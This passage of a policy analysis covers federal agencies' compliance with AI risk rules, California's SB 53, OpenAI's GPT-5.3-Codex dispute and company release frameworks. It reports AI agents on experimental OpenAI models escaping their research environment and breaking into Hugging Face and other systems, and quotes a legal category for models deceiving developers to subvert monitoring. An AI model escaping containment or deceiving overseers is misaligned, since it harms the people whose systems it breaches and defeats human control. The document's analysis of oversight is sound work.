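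The earlier memorandum also let an agency ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that OMB approved short extensions for five uses at the Department of Homeland Security. M-25-21 has no extension procedure. An agency that was behind schedule in 2026 could not ask an outside body for more time, which gave it a reason to look for another way to keep its system running.

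### What agencies had done by April 2026

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Their answers and their AI inventories (public lists of AI uses that most agencies must update at least once a year) show how far they had complied as of April 2026.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do and produced the fullest record. It completed nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results and breast exams, though a completed field does not prove that the testing was good. It retired four other uses or returned them to a pre-deployment stage. Those four are the best evidence in the survey that the deadline stopped anything, but the inventory does not show whether they had failed a test or only lacked paperwork.

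The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The previous inventory did not give risk levels, so an outsider cannot tell how many high-impact uses the department stopped, if any.

NASA also said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, monitoring protocols were still in progress and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had retired one high-impact pilot, and its inventory had no information about appeals for the other two high-impact uses. This might be acceptable, since the memorandum requires appeals only "when appropriate", but the department did not explain why they would be inappropriate.

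The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use had still not met all the requirements, so under the memorandum the EPA should have stopped it. The EPA instead told FedScoop that it was confirming the status of its systems and would take "any necessary corrective actions".

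The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. This may well have been correct, because people don't usually base decisions about anyone's rights on an assistant that drafts emails. But the change came as the deadline arrived, and it exempted both products from all seven practices.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, said it had not needed to terminate any AI uses, but it did not sort the uses in its inventory by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

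The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse because the department had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. Both are right that agencies had notice, though a long shutdown would plausibly delay a department's paperwork.

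### Four ways past the gate

An agency that had not finished the safeguards could keep its system running in four ways, which leave different amounts of evidence for the public.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency must publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A summary with the justification |
| Reclassification | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | A summary with the justification |
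| Return to pilot status | The chief AI officer, who certifies the pilot | No separate notice, though the inventory may show the new status |
| Silence | Nobody | Nothing appears, though the agency still owes an annual inventory |

Waivers have the strictest procedure. The chief AI officer must find, in writing and for the particular system, that a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The officer can renew it any number of times.

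Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using one. The waiver let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

Officials probably preferred reclassification because it is easier. A waiver requires a senior official to take responsibility for dropping a named safeguard, and the others still apply. A less senior official can reclassify a use, which removes all seven safeguards. Agencies must publish their reasons for both "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", but their inventories contained no explanation for some reclassified uses.

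The pilot exemption makes sense because an agency may need to try a system on a few people to learn whether it works. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, people should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable. But Vought sets no maximum scale or duration. An agency could relabel a system as a pilot after a year of ordinary use, and the public would see only the new label in the inventory.

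If an agency publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it complied in full or ignored the deadline, because it has to document the safeguards for OMB, not for the public. The New York researchers had the same difficulty with employers that posted no audit.

### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security used several of these routes, and its systems affect people who often have little power to object. In January 2026 it listed more than 200 AI uses, nearly 37 per cent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The active uses included 51 that were high-impact and 108 that were not. Another 46 were in a category presumed to be high-impact, but the department had determined that they were not.

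One of those 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it may deport. ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE's outputs are only addresses and do not serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals.

The department did classify Mobile Fortify as high-impact. ICE agents use this app to photograph someone's face or capture fingerprints and compare them with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, monitoring protocols, fail-safe or appeals process. ICE had less than three months to finish them or stop using the app.

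The department missed the April deadline for updating its inventory and posted a new version in July. Its entry for Mobile Fortify now states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory* (2026) notes that the entry gives no monitoring results or performance rate, and that ICE does not test the matching models itself because Customs and Border Protection operates them. It is unclear from the inventory whether ICE completed the safeguards by 3 April and published them late, or used the app in breach of the memorandum for weeks.

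FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had entered. ICE returned a licence-plate reader to pilot status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". If the tool had stayed in the deployed category, ICE would have had to finish the safeguards or stop using it.

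Some revisions made the inventory more accurate. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January list had described it as pre-deployment. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeals process was not applicable. ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, in use since 2019, scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened job applicants' CVs and had gone live in January before its pre-deployment testing was finished. The deadline may have contributed to these retirements, but the department published no reasons.

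### The arguments about Homeland Security

Critics object most to the department's use of human review to keep tools out of the high-impact category. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The memorandum supports the objection, because it does not exempt a system on the basis of human oversight alone. But the department can cite the footnote that distinguishes a tool used somewhere in a process from one whose output is a principal basis for the decision. It also says that officers review and validate ELITE's leads before deciding what to do.

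The answer should depend on what officers do with the addresses. If an officer checks an address against a recent court record and a utility bill, ELITE has only saved some searching. If the officer goes to a house only because ELITE produced the address, the output is the principal basis for the visit, and a mistake would harm the people who live there. A sentence in the inventory about review and validation does not show which usually happens. A sample of real cases would be far better evidence.

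The second dispute is about disclosure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general had found that the department omitted 66 AI uses on an internal list from its public reporting without formal justification. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. According to EconoTimes, they also argued that the public cannot use the inventory to assess the risks of specific systems.

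GAO's finding does not refute this, because GAO checked whether the required information was present and did not establish whether the systems were accurate. An agency could pass that check by answering "yes" in every box. The finding also predates the July revisions, which deleted some fields.

### A waiver for any rule

The Department of Homeland Security revised its internal AI policy, Directive 139-08, effective September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new version lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance of individuals and predictions of their future behaviour. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud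 before they happen.

Tom Bowman of CDT objects that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Wilkinson that a competent officer could write a justification for almost any waiver. ICE responded that its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that it would check whether any AI in the surveillance contract is consistent with the directive.

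ICE's answer does not resolve the objection, because a use can be consistent with the directive once the chief AI officer has waived the relevant ban. The directive limits this power in one respect by requiring waivers to be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", which includes M-25-21. If the officer excuses a high-impact system from one of the seven practices, the department must therefore still report to OMB and publish a summary.

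The department's own bans have no such safeguard. M-25-21 does not list prohibited uses, and it requires reporting only for waivers of its own requirements. The officer could therefore lift the surveillance ban without telling anyone outside the department, unless another law required disclosure. Bowman's criticism is most persuasive here. By comparison, the hospital's waiver came from a board committee and lasted at most fourteen days.

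### Hiring tools and the supply of reviewers

Other agencies use the same reasoning about human review, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has endorsed a version of it for hiring. On 27 August 2026, OPM advised that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and analyse hiring data is generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

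OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. It does not claim that a human's presence is enough. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but told Alder that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will obviously influence who gets the job.

OPM's argument works better for applicants whom the AI recommends than for those it doesn't. Suppose an agency receives 800 applications for one post and software scores them all. At ten minutes each, a personnel specialist would need 133 hours to read every application, but less than seven to read the top 40. Her review may justify the choice among those 40, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 760, so the score is the main reason for their rejection. Under OPM's test, using the score this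 way should count as high-impact.

Agencies under pressure to save time will be tempted to review only the top of the list, and some have fewer staff for reviews. At a conference in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk management framework. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, compared careless use of AI to handing a child a gun and favoured keeping humans involved.

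Rojas was talking mainly about software agents on computer networks, and one official's remarks do not describe the whole government. Still, they point to a practical problem with reclassification. An agency may decide that a tool is not high-impact because employees check its output. If the agency later loses half of those employees, the checks may exist in name only while the classification stays the same. M-25-21 lets the chief AI officer revisit the decision but does not require it when staffing falls.

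### Stopping a system through the contract

GSA has created a separate means of enforcement for suppliers, a contract clause covering large language models (the technology behind chatbots). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to procurement rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies across the government buy.

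Under the clause, the government can test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and can suspend use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed performance problems (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The supplier has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less reliable. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier cannot use its standard contract to avoid these duties.

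This gives officials a power to stop that does not require proof of a breach of M-25-21. If the government terminates an order because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

However, the clause specifies no test results that would require a suspension, and an official could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. It lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds unclear and somewhat alarming. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Anex-Ries thinks the final clause is much better than earlier drafts, which relied more heavily on "unbiased AI principles", but that it still leaves officials some room to put political pressure on suppliers.

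The clause helps most when a supplier has changed or misdescribed a model and the agency wants to stop using it. It helps less when the agency wants to keep a system that lacks safeguards, because the agency itself decides whether to suspend it. The clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, so a face-matching app like Mobile Fortify would normally fall outside it.

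## California's SB 53: a developer's own safety framework becomes enforceable

US federal agencies have to follow safeguards that the White House wrote, whereas in California the largest AI developers write their own, and the state can penalise them for not following them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier AI frameworks, the plans that developers publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Before then, the main developers had already published such plans voluntarily, but a company that ignored its own plan risked little more than criticism.

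### What developers must write, publish and report

The text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

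A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The act therefore does not cover biased hiring tools of the kind subject to audit in New York City.

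The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity, risks from using a model inside the company, and how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The developer has to address documents such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but the act doesn't require it to adopt either.

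The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

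The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

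### Who sets the threshold for release

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The law does not set a standard that a model must meet before release. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests, who decides and what happens after a bad result, and the state can then hold it to those choices.

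A developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will test its safeguards before it releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Releasing such a model without the test would then violate SB 53. If the framework promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the same release would probably be lawful. The firmer promise carries more legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer one. Public criticism of vague frameworks gives the company a reason to be specific, though probably a weaker one in the month before a launch.

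The act has no waiver procedure, but a developer that cannot meet a commitment can amend its framework without anyone's approval. It then has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, and the act doesn't require it to wait for publication before relying on the change. In principle, a developer could drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish the new framework three weeks later. However, it must summarise the steps it took under the framework in its transparency report, and a materially misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation.

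The hospital in the ISO/IEC 42001 example could make a failed trial conform by raising its own error limit. A California developer can similarly loosen its own thresholds, but it has to explain the change publicly. This is an improvement for outsiders, who can compare the old and new texts and ask why a threshold changed just before a launch.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the act came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as capable of helping to cause significant cyber harm, particularly if someone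 automated its use or ran it at scale.

The framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, in this case a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

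OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

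The timing of that clarification matters more than OpenAI's reply suggests. A company that changes its framework must publish the new text and give a reason. OpenAI was only explaining its framework if the autonomy condition was already in it. Otherwise, the safety report amended the framework without following that procedure, on the day when a narrower reading was most useful to the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

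A court would have to decide what the framework meant, with little guidance from the act. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and a judge might hesitate to impose a penalty over wording that supports two readings. The act excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but on its face this excuse does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

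OpenAI's reading also leaves open whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. A proxy evaluation measures something the tester believes goes along with the ability in question. OpenAI relied on proxies because, as it acknowledged, it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

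That benchmark result makes a negative result from proxy tests less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy the framework addressed. The people who interpreted the tests also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A better framework would have specified in advance whether the safeguards apply when the tests are inconclusive.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a penalty or lawsuit over the release. Officials may have investigated and concluded that OpenAI complied, or they may not have investigated at all. OpenAI kept selling the model in the meantime, and SB 53 did not require it to pause while officials decided whether it had complied.

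### What a breach costs

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the act sets a low floor because a company can adopt the plan it chooses and change it as needed. The penalty is also low compared with the cost of postponing a major model, as the inequality from the first section (D < pF + L) shows.

Suppose a developer can meet a commitment in its framework only by delaying a release. The penalty F is $1 million, the maximum for one violation. The company puts the chance p of having to pay it at 0.2 and expects no other losses, so L is zero. The right-hand side is then

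0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0 = $200,000

If the delay costs more than $200,000, breaking the framework is cheaper than waiting. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the penalty, takes in $200,000 about every three and a half hours. Delaying one model wouldn't stop all of that revenue, but a week's delay to a flagship model would probably still cost far more than $200,000. The penalty alone could not deter a breach that saved more than $1 million, even if the company were certain to pay. Under the earlier $10 million maximum, the expected penalty in this example would have been $2 million.

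The example assumes a single violation and the full penalty. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat one release as one violation or count each missing safeguard separately. Twenty-five violations at the same odds would make the expected penalty $5 million. The value of 0.2 for p is also invented. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has been made public, which suggests that p may be lower, but one disputed release is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

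The example also omits a third choice, which is to amend the framework. This may cost the company less than either a delay or a breach. If it can publish a plausible reason for dropping a commitment, it has little need to risk the penalty.

In practice, L is unlikely to be zero. A developer that breaks its published safety plan may lose business customers or staff, have to answer to investors, and face claims under older laws that carry their own penalties. If the omitted safeguard would have prevented an accident, the company also bears some of the accident's cost. In the example, if the delay would cost $5 million, waiting is cheaper once the company expects more than $4.8 million in other losses. A company that sells to banks and governments could lose more than that from a single large contract.

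These losses mostly depend on somebody finding out. SB 53 makes that more likely by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The late amendments removed contractors from these protections, so they don't cover some of the people who might notice that a developer had skipped a test.

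### The incidents that the reporting duty missed

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment. In November, the California Attorney General's Office filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI later found similar attacks, including on foreign government databases of health information, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

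The state nevertheless said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury
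- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody reported that the July break-in to another company's computers had injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories don't apply. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

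The fourth category requires no injury and is harder to dismiss. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but not behaviour in a test of some other ability. The state could reply that a model can get past a control without deceiving its developer. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. That seems a fairer reading of the text than concluding that none did. Either way, the public learned about these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

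The models were also still experimental. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available for third parties to use. A model that only the company's own researchers run doesn't trigger that duty. But a developer's safety framework must cover internal use, so a developer that broke a published commitment about internal testing could owe a penalty even if the resulting incident was not reportable.

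Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, which offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not, including an injunction that could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Nothing in the complaint has been proven yet, but the suit gives a company deciding whether to skip a safeguard a concrete reason to set L above zero.

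The case also shows how hard it is for the state to check what a developer discloses. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* the state's allegation that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. If that is accurate, even the attorney general struggled to get a full list of incidents that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

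### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both proposals address the gap the July incidents exposed, because they would apply before a model reaches any customer.

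Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies. Monitoring requires staff, computing power and review committees, which are harder for a newer company to afford. OpenAI had made the same argument in 2025 when it opposed state rules, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

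The objection has limited force while the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would matter more if California extended them to smaller developers. OpenAI also had its own reasons to speak up. It had already improved its safeguards after July, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rule that made its competitors do the same would reduce its disadvantage. This self-interest is no argument against the rule, because a company that wants to delay a release for safety reasons loses less if its rivals must wait too, which lowers D.

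### New York, Illinois and "trust but verify"

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach. Under the amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a provision, in the bill the legislature originally passed, that would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision would have set a legal standard for release that the developer did not write.

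*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. It defends the general approach as a response to what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

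The argument is strongest on thresholds. In 2025 a legislature could not easily have written a test for long-range autonomy that would still be useful a year later, and OpenAI itself had no definitive test. Publishing frameworks also made the Codex dispute possible, because it gave the Midas Project a text to compare with the release.

SB 53 itself is much weaker on the "verify" half. OES reviews incident reports, but the act gives it no power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or stop a release. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used them voluntarily. Ziosi and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's writers have since moved to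 the institutions it discusses, one to Anthropic and another to OES.

### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would cover more companies than SB 53 does and extend to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, adds that it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

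| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
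| Outside evaluators | The developer describes its own approach | The state assigns evaluators to large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | OES can issue emergency orders |

The bill would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, and to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The change from revenue to spending would close another gap, since a company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything.

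Embedded evaluators would change enforcement most. They would work inside the large developers, so the state would no longer have to rely on a published summary or wait for a whistleblower. Because the state would assign them, a developer could not pick a lenient one. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more truthfully when the plants did not choose or pay them, which gives some reason for optimism. However, those auditors were checking emissions against a legal limit. An evaluator with only the developer's own threshold could report that the developer missed it, but would find it harder to show that the threshold was too lax.

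People who work inside a company for years may also start to see its problems as the company does. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that the examiners it stationed at the largest banks were often too deferential. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but would give more people access to valuable secrets. The state would also compete for qualified evaluators with the companies they evaluate. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory AI audits.

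The emergency orders would fill the largest gap in SB 53 by letting OES act without first winning a lawsuit. Waiting 15 days for a report and then arguing over subpoenas for months would not help against an attack that is over in three days. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, OES could use the orders to contain a critical safety incident or require disclosure of information about one. One objection is that officials would be acting quickly on incomplete information, and that an order to shut down a widely used model could interrupt services that businesses and hospitals depend on. Short time limits and rapid court review would address much of this concern.

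Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. He also expects critics to call it regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. He rejects this because the meaningful restrictions fall on the frontier companies, which would be at a disadvantage. He is probably right about OpenAI and Google, but it is less clear that he is right about a developer that has just passed $100 million in research spending and has little revenue. That company would have to accommodate evaluators and meet the one-hour deadline with a much smaller staff.

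Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and that Bonta and his department are co-sponsors. A second bill introduced on the same day, SB 27, would go further by capping the share of computing power that developers use for AI research and delaying their use of new models in that research. Congress could still override either bill, because a comprehensive federal AI bill is pending. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

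Judging by the summary from Bauer-Kahan's office, AB 1 would not require a developer to get state approval for an ordinary release. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an embedded evaluator might have seen the disputed wording and the proxy tests before the launch and warned OES. OpenAI would still have decided whether to launch, unless the release amounted to an emergency.

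## OpenAI and Anthropic: release decisions under commercial pressure

Under SB 53, California can penalise OpenAI and Anthropic for breaking their own safety frameworks, but each company still decides when to release a model. Both first published rules for that decision in 2023. They sell to the same businesses and programmers, so either may lose customers to the other if it holds back a finished model.

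### The two release gates

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, staff test new models for three dangerous abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

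Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for a model to commit serious sabotage, and AI that greatly speeds up research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | One report on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards | Risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months |
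| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board, some of whose members an outside trust elects |
| If a rival moves first | It may lower its requirements, on certain conditions | It promises to delay only if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
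| Who can change the rules | Company leaders | The board, after consulting the trust |

OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and senior management can reject its advice.

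The board committee is more independent. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. This testimony is better evidence than any policy document, because Kolter was describing under oath what the committee had done.

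OpenAI's safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. The clause attracted attention as soon as OpenAI published it, and *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described it as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

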